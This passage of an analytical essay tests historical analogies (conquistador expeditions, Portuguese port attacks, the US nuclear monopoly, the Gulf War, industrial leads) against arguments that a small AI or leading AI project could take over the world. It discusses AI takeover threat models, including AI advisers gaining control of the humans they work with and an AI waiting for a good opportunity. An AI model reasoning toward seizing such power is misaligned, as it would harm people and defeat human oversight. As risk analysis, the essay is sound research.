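| 1526 | Pizarro, Pacific coast | Failed: turned back after seeing signs of Inca wealth |
| 1527 | Montejo, Yucatán | Failed: withdrew |
| 1528 | Narváez, Florida | Failed: only four of about 300 men who marched inland reached Mexico |
| 1531 | Pizarro, Peru | Succeeded |
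| 1531 | Ordás, Orinoco | Failed: left without a lasting settlement |
| 1533 | Heredia, Cartagena | Succeeded |
| 1534 | Alvarado, northern Inca lands | Failed: rivals got there first |
| 1535 | Alcazaba, Patagonia | Failed: mutineers killed him |
| 1536 | Mendoza, Río de la Plata | Failed: settlers left Buenos Aires in 1541 |
| 1536 | Gutiérrez, Veragua | Failed: hunger and disease |
| 1539 | De Soto, Florida and inland | Failed: he died and about half his men reached Mexico |

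By this count, five of the conquistadors' 19 expeditions (26%) succeeded. Three of those five only gained footholds in Nicaragua and on the coast of what is now Colombia, so they are poor precedents for taking over the world.

The exact percentage means little because several choices behind it are debatable. Survivors of Ojeda's and Mendoza's expeditions founded other towns that lasted more than ten years. Pizarro's three voyages could count as one effort, and Montejo's son eventually conquered much of Yucatán from a base already on the mainland. Some borderline cases could also be added. Pedrarias Dávila took over an existing colony in Panama in 1514, Cristóbal de Olid died in Honduras after rebelling against Cortés, and the Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556.

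Settling all these questions in the conquistadors' favour gives 11 successes in 20 ventures. Settling them the other way, and adding four short ventures that were partly exploration, gives 5 in 23. The success rate is therefore between about a fifth and a little over a half.

The true figure may be even lower, since small companies that vanished are the most likely to be missing from any list. Even large failures get little attention. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, an essay on eight recent books, notes that most histories of the conquest of Peru mention Pedro de Alvarado's expedition only in passing. Alvarado led Spaniards and enslaved Indigenous and Black people across the snowbound Andes. Many people died on the crossing, and Alvarado then discovered that another conquistador had already founded a city in the region he wanted.

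The rule also leaves out expeditions that started from mainland colonies, and those expeditions had mixed results. Jiménez de Quesada conquered the Muisca of highland Colombia, which supports Kokotajlo's argument. Almagro in Chile and Coronado in what is now the south-western United States came back with nothing.

Several of the failures help test his explanation. Alvarado, Montejo and Ordás had all served under Cortés, and Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains. They had much the same weapons and the experience that is supposed to explain the conquests. De Soto also had more than three times as many men as Pizarro had brought to meet Atahualpa. These men had won in one place and failed in another, so the target probably mattered as much as the attacker's skill.

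### Afonso's ports

Afonso's forces moved against major ports seven times. He forced Hormuz to submit in 1507, but some of his captains deserted and he had to leave. At Calicut in January 1510, the defenders drove the Portuguese back to their ships and killed one of their commanders. Afonso took Goa that spring, lost it within months and retook it in November. He captured Malacca in 1511, failed at Aden in 1513 and gained Hormuz without a battle in 1515.

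Three of the seven attacks led to lasting control, and Afonso ended up with three of the five ports. He also sacked several smaller towns on the coast of Oman in 1507. Counting these towns would improve his record in battle, though he made no attempt to hold them.

Aden was a clear defeat. A participant's report in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* describes rotten ladders collapsing under the men climbing them, and then a hasty, disorderly retreat. The participant thought that the city's only strength was its walls and that the attackers had lacked the rams, ladders and picks to get past them.

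Aden also mattered strategically because it guards the entrance to the Red Sea, one of the main routes between the Indian Ocean and the Mediterranean. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. But the plan was to keep everyone else out of the trade, and the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea without Aden. Afonso built a very profitable network of bases with very few men, but he did not get a monopoly.

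Continuing the list to 1525 would add a victory at Bahrain, a defeat with heavy losses at Aceh in Sumatra, and a fort at nearby Pasai that the Portuguese soon gave up. They also failed outside the Indian Ocean in 1521, when a Chinese fleet expelled them from Tunmen, near modern Hong Kong. Tunmen does not belong in a count of attacks on ports, because the Chinese were the attackers.

### By expedition or by empire

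Kokotajlo could reply that most of the failed expeditions never met a great power. Hunger, disease, cold and mutiny ended many of them, and those failures provide little evidence about whether 500 men can defeat an empire.

Five of the 19 expeditions targeted the lands of the Aztecs or Incas: Cortés's, Alvarado's and all three of Pizarro's. Two of the five succeeded. No imperial army defeated the other three. Pizarro turned back twice without fighting one, and Alvarado lost out to other Spaniards. Counting empires instead of expeditions gives a success rate of two out of two, because both empires fell.

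The count by expedition estimates how often a company that sets out to seize territory will succeed, while the count by empire estimates how often a rich state will fall once such companies start arriving. The second figure can be much higher than the first, because an empire may face many attempts and will fall if one succeeds.

Suppose each attempt has a 26% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

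1 − 0.74ⁿ

That is about 59% for three attempts, 78% for five and 95% for ten. Real attempts were not independent, since later conquistadors learned from earlier ones and so did some defenders. But the calculation shows that a defender can be likely to lose eventually even if most attempts fail. A government worried about many AI systems would need to consider the chance that at least one succeeds, while someone judging one particular system would need the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

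Two empires are far too few to support a general rate of conquest, and choosing to count empires favours the conquerors. Alistair Hennessy, a historian at the University of Warwick, points out that the centralised, farming empires fell quickly while nomadic and jungle peoples stayed unconquered for centuries. The empires may have fallen faster because invaders could capture a ruler, seize a capital and recruit resentful subjects. The European record in the sixteenth century would look much less impressive if it were measured by peoples or territory conquered.

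Even with the failures counted, luck alone is a poor explanation for the victories of Cortés and Pizarro, so Kokotajlo was right to look for a cause. If such an expedition had only a 1% chance of winning, 19 attempts would produce two or more victories only about 1.5% of the time.

### Disease

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox, measles and other infections from Europe and Africa had ruined the American empires, and that the conquerors' weapons and strategy had mattered relatively little. Smallpox probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir a few years before Pizarro's final expedition. Two surviving sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where people had more resistance to these diseases and Europeans conquered little territory until the late nineteenth century, although in his view many African societies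 had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas.

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He had described the lesson as a small force taking over a region 10,000 times its size. He also argued that if disease had destroyed 90% of the defenders' strength, the lesson would still hold for a region 1,000 times the force's size, which he found almost as striking.

Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses more than nine-tenths of its power, because its chain of command breaks down, its fields go untended and it may hardly function as a society at all. Another participant suggested that Barnett meant a loss of 99.9% or more. A 99.9% loss would turn a ratio of 10,000 to 1 into 10 to 1, and a victory by well-armed, well-led outsiders would no longer be very surprising.

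The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo, at least in Mexico. The 90% figure describes the population loss after repeated epidemics over many decades, and Kokotajlo later estimated the loss at the time of the conquests at closer to 50%. Smallpox reached Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés, after he had entered Tenochtitlan and taken the emperor hostage. It struck his local allies as well as his enemies, but it probably helped him in the final siege, because it swept through the capital between his flight and his return and killed the new emperor.

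The case for disease is stronger in Peru, because without the epidemic there might have been no civil war. Kokotajlo answered that civil wars are common and that an invader can exploit one whatever started it. He added the qualifier "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, but removed it after reading three histories of the period.

He also suggested testing the disease explanation against the Black Death, which killed a comparable share of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. If disease explains the conquests, small bands of outsiders should have taken over European states too. He predicted that this had mostly not happened, though he had not looked into it. If he is right, an epidemic is not enough by itself to let a small force take over, though Cortés and Pizarro may still have needed one.

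### Whose conquest was it?

Both sides of the argument about the 90% treat the conquests as contests between a few hundred Europeans and millions of Indigenous Americans. Dyck says scholars have spent most of five centuries asking the "same misleading question" of how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires. Recent historians ask instead how Europeans and various Indigenous groups came to fight on the same side, each for their own reasons.

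Kokotajlo's own figures give Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of his army. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. The attackers were therefore outnumbered by a little under 4 to 1 at worst, and they may have had the larger army. An army of that size could take a city without its success needing a special explanation.

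Dyck cites work showing that Nahuas from central Mexico also far outnumbered Spaniards in the conquest of Guatemala, and that thousands of Cañari warriors marched with the conquistador Belalcázar in the northern Inca lands. The historian Stefan Rinke describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* has shaped much of this work, now thinks even "native allies" is misleading, since local leaders often started the alliances themselves.

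Fernando Cervantes gives the conquistadors a larger part, arguing that they transformed Europe's view of the world more or less through their own agency. Dyck finds this hard to accept. Such disagreements are difficult to settle because few people who lived through the last days of Inca rule left a record of them, and Spaniards who had not taken part wrote most of the printed accounts.

The alliances weaken the claim that a tiny force can defeat an enormous one. But Kokotajlo always regarded diplomacy as a large part of how the conquistadors won, so he can still claim that a small group joined a conflict among much larger ones and was in charge some years later. The Spaniards broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them too. This may be the more relevant story for someone worried about AI advisers gaining control of the humans they work with.

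The betrayal took longer than the battles, though, and had other causes. By Kokotajlo's own account, Spanish control of Peru was complete only in 1572, 40 years after Pizarro met Atahualpa. During those decades more settlers and soldiers arrived from Spain, and epidemics kept killing the local population. Kokotajlo has wondered whether disease helped the Spaniards dominate their former allies in Mexico. If it did, a small force could win the war with better weapons and clever diplomacy, but these weren't enough to keep control afterwards.

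### Europe's wider record

The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks the familiar story of European conquest suffers from a selection problem. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019) he attacks the military revolution thesis, which says that constant war made European states unusually good at fighting. According to Kinkel's (2019) review of the book, the thesis holds that between 1450 and 1750 guns and new kinds of fortress required larger and better-trained armies, which in turn required larger bureaucracies to run them.

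Sharman replies that the forces Europeans sent overseas were mostly small bands of semi-private adventurers. When Portugal and the Habsburgs did commit huge numbers of men and large sums to North Africa, they achieved very little. Outside the Americas, Europeans held at best some coastal ports until well into the eighteenth century, often because a local ruler let them. According to a review of *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books, he blames the usual story on a tendency to "string together Western victories from Cortes and da Gama" to the nineteenth century.

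In the article *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies, as they did in Mexico, and above all by deferring to powerful states they could not beat.

A count of attempted conquests leaves out the targets that attackers chose to avoid. Afonso attacked port cities but never tried to conquer the Ming or Ottoman empires. If attackers avoid the strongest targets, their success rate will be higher than it would have been against average ones. Similarly, an AI that waited for a good opportunity might have an excellent success rate, but a forecaster would also need to know how often such opportunities come up.

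Sharman sometimes chooses the end date that suits his case. He writes that "Europeans didn't win in the end" because their empires fell. But Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, long enough to count as lasting control by any reasonable test, and the people it conquered in 1521 never got their empire back. Sharman may also understate European advantages late in his period. By the 1790s the British East India Company had more revenue than any other power in India, and British control of the sea helped it defeat Mysore.

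Books about failure can also choose their cases by outcome. The Spectator's *The great explorers of the past dismissed as mercenary opportunists* describes how Simon Park, who teaches Portuguese history and literature at Oxford, aims to retell early European exploration as a story of disasters. Such a history is useful for finding missing cases, but not for estimating how often expeditions failed.

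### Possible, but how often?

Kokotajlo concludes only that conquest by a small force is "occasionally possible", a weaker claim than many that people could use it to support. One sound example is enough to establish a possibility, and Cortés's conquest of Mexico shows that the weaker side can end up ruling the stronger. Fourteen failed expeditions, including the one in which Narváez's men died in Florida, cannot refute that.

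The examples have to be sound, however, and they prove less than his four premises suggest. They show that a small group of outsiders can come to rule a large region by joining its wars and taking over the winning side, but not that a modest lead in technology is enough. In Mexico and Peru the lead may have been large, and local armies and disease also helped.

The conquistadors had another advantage that an AI might lack. The Aztecs and Incas could not attack Spain, so when one expedition failed, another could sail. An AI that tried to seize power and failed would be within reach of the people it had attacked, and they might not allow a second attempt.

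Kokotajlo also says that takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think, which is a stronger claim than that it is possible. For some readers, the conclusion is reasonable. A reader might be 90% sure that nobody can take over without more power than everyone else combined. If that rule is false, she thinks a small AI would have a 20% chance of taking over, so her overall estimate is 0.1 × 20%, or 2%. If the story of Cortés convinces her that the rule is false, her estimate should rise to 20%, a tenfold increase from a single case. But the 20% was her own guess about AI from the start, and no number of similar conquests would show whether it should have been 5% or 50%.

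## Nuclear weapons, the Gulf War and other military leads

Arms races may resemble a race between AI projects more closely than the conquistadors' voyages do. Both sides usually knew they were competing, and historians can date most of the results. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses six races between the United States and the Soviet Union to estimate how far ahead a leading AI project might be.

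| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Bostrom's approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 60 months |

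The gaps average about 26 months, though none falls between 4 and 36 months. Bostrom concludes that leads of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. A lead of that length would usually be long enough for the leader to finish a fast takeoff alone.

He thinks a modest lead could also be enough in a slower takeoff. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that mostly improves itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach superintelligence three months before its rival had AI that mostly improved itself.

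The individual gaps depend on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet fusion test of August 1953 came only nine months after the American one, but the Soviet device got only part of its energy from fusion. Bostrom's 36 months fits the Soviet test of a full two-stage bomb in November 1955. Alan Shepard flew in space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin, but no American orbited the Earth until ten months after Gagarin did. The missile dates fit the years when each country had weapons ready to fire. If the first successful long flight counts instead, the Soviet Union was ahead by 15 months. Using the alternative date in all three cases lowers the average only slightly, to about 25 months, but it puts the Soviet Union ahead of the United States in missiles.

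### The races that are missing

Bostrom chose six technologies that both superpowers considered important for military or symbolic reasons, and both countries completed all six. Landing people on the Moon fits that description of importance as well as any of them, but the Soviet Union never did it, so there is no gap to measure. Both countries also spent years on nuclear-powered bombers that neither put into service. Leaving out races that only one country finished makes the typical lead look too short.

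Secret leads are missing too. Bostrom mentions that British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. He thinks such mathematical discoveries may resemble AI more than rockets do, because they need no new physical infrastructure.

But a longer lead would not necessarily have given the leader more power. By Bostrom's account, China kept a monopoly on silk for more than 2,000 years, and this did not give it control of Rome. None of the winners of the six races in his table gained control of its rival either. Bostrom uses the table only as evidence of how long leads are, and it can't show how long a lead must be for the leader to gain that control.

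Bostrom also explains that followers catch up with the help of spies, published research and the leader's proof that the goal is achievable. However, he compares a follower to a racing cyclist who is sheltered by the rider in front only while staying close. A project that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries even if it can see them.

### The American nuclear monopoly

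The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with one until the Soviet test of August 1949. Its advantage outlasted this monopoly because the Soviet Union at first had few bombs and poor means of delivering them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) dates the American lead in numbers and capability to the 1940s and 1950s, and says much of it was gone by the early 1960s.

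For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had few bombs and limited means of using them. According to figures the government later declassified, its stockpile was 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. The military stored the early bombs in parts. The historian David Rosenberg found that assembling one took 39 men more than two days, and that as late as 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs.

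Some people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Senior American officers also argued for preventive war, though *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports that the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. In 1950 the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech. Dwight Eisenhower later objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

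Matthews and Eisenhower both spoke after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, when the Soviet Union could have hit back with a few bombs. Their remarks are therefore weak evidence of why the United States held back between 1945 and 1949.

### Three ways to code one case

A researcher adding this case to a list of military leads could code it in three ways.

On one reading, the American nuclear monopoly was an advantage that was not decisive. In May 1949 an American military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but not to make the government surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War. A member of Grace's reading group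 made a similar argument, pointing out that the country had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.

The American nuclear monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948. But a failed threat shows only that Soviet leaders doubted the United States would attack. They may have been right, regardless of what an attack could have achieved.

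The second possibility is that a country had a decisive advantage but did not use it. Another member of Grace's group argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. This is hard to believe, because the United States had only two bombs at the end of 1945 and nine a year later. The claim is more plausible for the early 1950s, since by 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 120. If the American lead was ever decisive, it was probably after the monopoly had ended. Even then, destroying Soviet cities would not have given the United States an army large enough to govern the Soviet Union, or protected American allies in Europe.

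The third possibility is that the lead was too short to judge. The stockpile was tiny until 1948, so the United States had both a monopoly and a substantial number of bombs for only about a year. A government given 20 years might have found a way to use such a position without a war. But rivals end leads by catching up, so a rule that excluded cases like this one for being short would leave a sample made up mostly of leaders whose rivals failed to catch up.

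How the monopoly is coded makes a large difference in a small sample. Laplace's rule can also be used to estimate the chance that the next comparable lead would give its holder the power to dominate. The estimate is 33% if the monopoly is coded as not decisive, 67% if it is coded as decisive but unused, and 50% if it is dropped. The evidence favours coding it as not decisive for 1945 to 1948. The question is more open for the early 1950s, and researchers should treat those years as a separate case instead of grouping both periods under "monopoly".

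### A hundred hours in Iraq

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. He says Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

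Aschenbrenner then argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. This depends on his assumption that AI would compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of progress, but a lead of one year would equal only ten. The Gulf War could at most show how much advantage a gap of 20 to 30 years gives, and it is no evidence that AI would open such a gap so quickly.

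The military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, agrees that the result was extraordinary. He puts the coalition's losses at 240 dead out of 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. But he disagrees with Aschenbrenner about the numbers on each side, saying that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, though it had no such advantage in several of the main battles.

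Biddle also doubts that technology alone explains the result. American marines fought mostly with tanks from the 1960s that lacked the army's thermal sights and modern armour, and they lost fewer tanks than the army did. In training exercises in the Californian desert, army units with the newest tanks usually lost to a skilled opposing force simulating older Soviet tanks. Poor Iraqi soldiering can't fully explain the result either, because earlier armies had fought about as badly but inflicted far heavier losses.

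His explanation is that advanced weapons made the Iraqis' mistakes far more damaging. Iraq's Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a shell, and they showed the Americans where to aim. Its forward posts failed to warn of the ground attack. After weeks of bombing, crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, so many were probably in air-raid shelters when American tanks opened fire.

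Biddle tested this idea with computer simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment wiped out an Iraqi brigade.

| Version of the battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As fought, with both Iraqi errors | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in | about 2 |
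| Both errors, but Americans lack thermal sights | 16 |
| Both errors, but Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Both errors, but Americans advance in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both errors, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles despite having all their technology. This is good evidence against treating 1991 as a measure of what technology does by itself. But correcting only one error barely helped, and Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker's weapons are, the closer to perfect the defence has to be. An attacker with a much larger lead might win even if the defender made only the mistakes that any human army makes, although the simulations did not test a lead that large.

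Biddle defended his account against critics, including Daryl Press and Thomas Keaney, in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). The main difficulty in applying his account to AI is that it treats skill and technology as separate. An advanced AI might provide both, by designing better weapons and by planning operations with fewer mistakes than human officers make.

### Winning the battle and losing the country

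The Gulf War was also a limited victory. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The coalition had a prior lead that helped it win, but it did not gain control of its enemy, as a precedent for decisive strategic advantage would require.

Sceptics prefer to cite Vietnam and Afghanistan. The United States lost more than 58,000 troops in Vietnam and withdrew in 1973, and its ally South Vietnam fell two years later. In Afghanistan, the United States and its local allies drove the Taliban from power within about two months in 2001, but the Taliban recaptured Kabul in August 2021. Anyone recording the outcome at the end of 2001 would have counted Afghanistan, like the Gulf War, as a quick victory for advanced technology.

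The American wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan show that a large technological lead doesn't reliably bring political control, even over a poor country. They are weaker evidence about a state with a lead over every other state, because North Vietnam received weapons from the Soviet Union and China, and the Taliban had shelter in Pakistan. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could presumably cut off that kind of help. The United States also limited the force it was willing to use in both wars.

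American planners seem to have drawn lessons selectively. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how successful air campaigns in the 1990s persuaded them that the United States could achieve its aims largely through air power. They believed this even though local ground forces had also fought in Bosnia and Kosovo. They also didn't take the 1993 failure in Somalia mainly as a sign that technology had limits.

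### Studies that start with more than famous victories

Biddle extended his argument in *Military Power* (2004), which draws on statistics, simulations and studies of three campaigns. In one of these, Operation Goodwood in 1944, a British attack in Normandy stalled even though the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. He argues that since about 1918 the best protection against modern firepower has been a demanding set of tactics built on cover, dispersion and close cooperation between different kinds of unit, and that armies which master them are much less vulnerable to better weapons.

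Biddle also found that standard measures of national strength predicted military results no better than a coin toss. Most of those measures count quantities such as population, troops, steel production and military spending, which are a poor guide to whose weapons were better, so the finding is weak evidence against the importance of technology.

The political scientist Michael Beckley reached a result more favourable to advanced states. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that he studied 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that income per person was the best single predictor of which side did better, measured by the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. Vietnam is the obvious exception. Richer countries tend to have better-trained soldiers and more reliable supplies as well as better equipment, so the result is stronger evidence for the advantage of general development than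 for that of any one weapon.

Beckley also identified a selection problem in using wars to measure strength. Governments seldom fight when everybody can see who would win, because the weaker side usually gives in first. The wars that do occur are disproportionately close ones, or ones in which the weaker side cares much more about the result. Strength could therefore be very important even if the stronger side wins half of all wars. Lists of wars make military leads look weaker than they are because they omit the cases where the weaker side gave in without fighting.

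Lindley and Schildkraut counted outcomes from the point where a state decides to attack. In their database, states that started wars won more than 70% of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. The attackers were not always ahead in technology, so these are not success rates for technological leaders, but they show that an average over several centuries could be badly misleading about the present.

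Battle counts are also of little use for judging how long a lead lasts. Michael Horowitz studied this in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), using four innovations: the battle fleets of the early twentieth century, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. He compared how much each cost to adopt and how much an organisation had to change to use it. To assess the organisational change, he considered how much a force experimented, how old it was and how narrowly it defined its main task.

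His theory predicts that the first adopter will keep its lead longest when an innovation is both expensive and disruptive. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* was expensive, but other rich navies could use ships like it without reorganising much, and Germany had its own within about three years. Carriers required navies to reorganise around aircraft. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, but the United States and Japan overtook it. The United States adopted carriers most fully, and after 1945 it kept its lead for decades because few countries could afford large carrier fleets and fewer could operate them well.

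Horowitz's four cases are too few to give a rate, and all of them were innovations that mattered. A study of which leads last would also need to include weapons that were expected to matter a great deal but disappointed. Trevor Dupuy, a soldier and military historian whose work the Dupuy Institute summarises, thought new weapons usually disappointed. He argued that armies had rarely matched them with suitable tactics, and that no new weapon except nuclear weapons had changed the balance of power until armies did so.

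### Would AI be an exception?

Much recent work on AI agrees with Dupuy and Horowitz that adoption is a bottleneck. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American security experts for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, and the experts often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

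*Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think AI progress is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends on large numbers of important weapons, and robotics has advanced too slowly for factories to produce them much faster. The paper also argues that current security cannot stop a determined state from stealing an AI model. Theft would spare a rival much of the expense that, in Horowitz's terms, protects a leader.

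People who expect AI to differ from past weapons can answer some of these objections. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a serious danger, so he wants AI companies to improve their security. But he expects superintelligence to solve robotics, after which robot factories could build billions of drones and give the leader an advantage in numbers as well as technology. If he is right, armies' slow adoption of past weapons is a poor guide, because AI would do much of the work needed to adopt it. In Grace's reading group, Paul Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would probably bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such fast changes, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

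*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) names two conditions for a decisive military advantage. AI must produce a sudden leap in military capability, and it must undermine a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The usual analogies don't test the second condition, since neither the Soviet Union before August 1949 nor Iraq in 1991 had nuclear weapons. A better test is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had roughly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but its leaders still feared that a few Soviet warheads would get through.

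Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and missile defences to improve dramatically. As a recent example of superior defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%. If the missiles had been nuclear, the other 1% would have caused three nuclear explosions, so defences would have to become much better than that to stop a nuclear attack.

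Submarines are probably the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, producing a century's worth of progress at the old rate by 2040. Submarines planned today could then be obsolete before the last of them entered service. But AI might also help submarines hide. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study that Pruet and colleagues cite, treats hiding and finding as a contest in which both sides can use AI. The leader would need to gain more in finding submarines than its rival gained in hiding them.

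A rival might attack before that happens. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases in which one country is permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI grow gradually, the weaker country has little reason to attack, because it can live with being somewhat behind. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker country may prefer to strike while it still can. There is little historical evidence about that choice. The Cold War precedents in *Superintelligence Strategy* are Russell's proposal and an American plan to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both, the attacker would have been the country already ahead.

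## Industrial leads and how fast they spread

Many people who doubt that AI will give anyone a decisive strategic advantage take the Industrial Revolution as their model. They expect AI progress to be continuous and to happen in many companies and countries at once, so that the leader always has rivals close behind. Paul Christiano has said the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted this forecast for the sake of argument. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to. ("Soft" is his word for a slow takeoff.)

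### Thirty years ahead of everyone

Kokotajlo compared countries with chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about that advantage over the entire world of 1910, if the whole country had been sent back in time. His evidence came from ships, aircraft and colonies. For instance, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and a pilot in a dogfight with planes 30 years older would be limited only by ammunition.

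He concluded that a great power 30 years ahead of all the others could have taken over the world. He reasoned that a three-year lead should be enough if progress becomes 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months if it becomes 100 times faster.

In his model, a project could build up such a lead without out-researching the rest of the world combined. Every project can use all public discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so whichever has the most secrets is ahead. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, because they would still depend on people. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still built its first bomb four years after the United States. He also thought a project could keep its discoveries off the market for years if it had a rich backer like DeepMind's parent company, which was covering DeepMind's losses.

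In one example, he mistakenly equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50 years. Six months would be worth 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

A reader objected that 1939 Germany would have collapsed if moved to 1910. Its army and factories depended on imports, and the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough fuel or good enough steel. German tanks would have run out of petrol somewhere in western Europe. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered the region before its economy failed, or adapted within a year or two, but he later conceded that the reader might be right.

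The objection weakens the thought experiment more than the claim behind it, because a country that had pulled 30 years ahead by its own efforts would have had time to find fuel and build up suppliers. But the objection is a reasonable concern for AI, since the leading projects depend on chips that no country can make alone.

Kokotajlo's examples also favour the side with newer technology. A newer warship or fighter plane usually beats an older one, but newer equipment helps an army much less when it has to occupy a country. No great power has ever been 30 years ahead of all the others in every important technology, so nobody can count how often such a lead was decisive.

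### Distance and time

A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. This was a more serious problem, and none of the argument's critics had found it. He explained it in early 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and recommended leaving the original essay out of a collection of the best posts of 2019.

Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and could make up the difference in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas.

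A four-month lead is still too short at the faster pace, because Kokotajlo had already allowed for that pace when he reduced the necessary lead from 30 years to three. Thirty years at the old pace and three years at the new one both produce 3,000 ideas. A leader that is 300 ideas ahead has a tenth of the lead it needs at either pace.

The result is different if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. In the example above, the leader would still be three years ahead after the speed-up, and its lead would have grown to 3,000 ideas.

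If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research also moves the follower forward. The leader's advantage in capability then grows only slightly, while the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level shrinks dramatically. So the argument depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own work.

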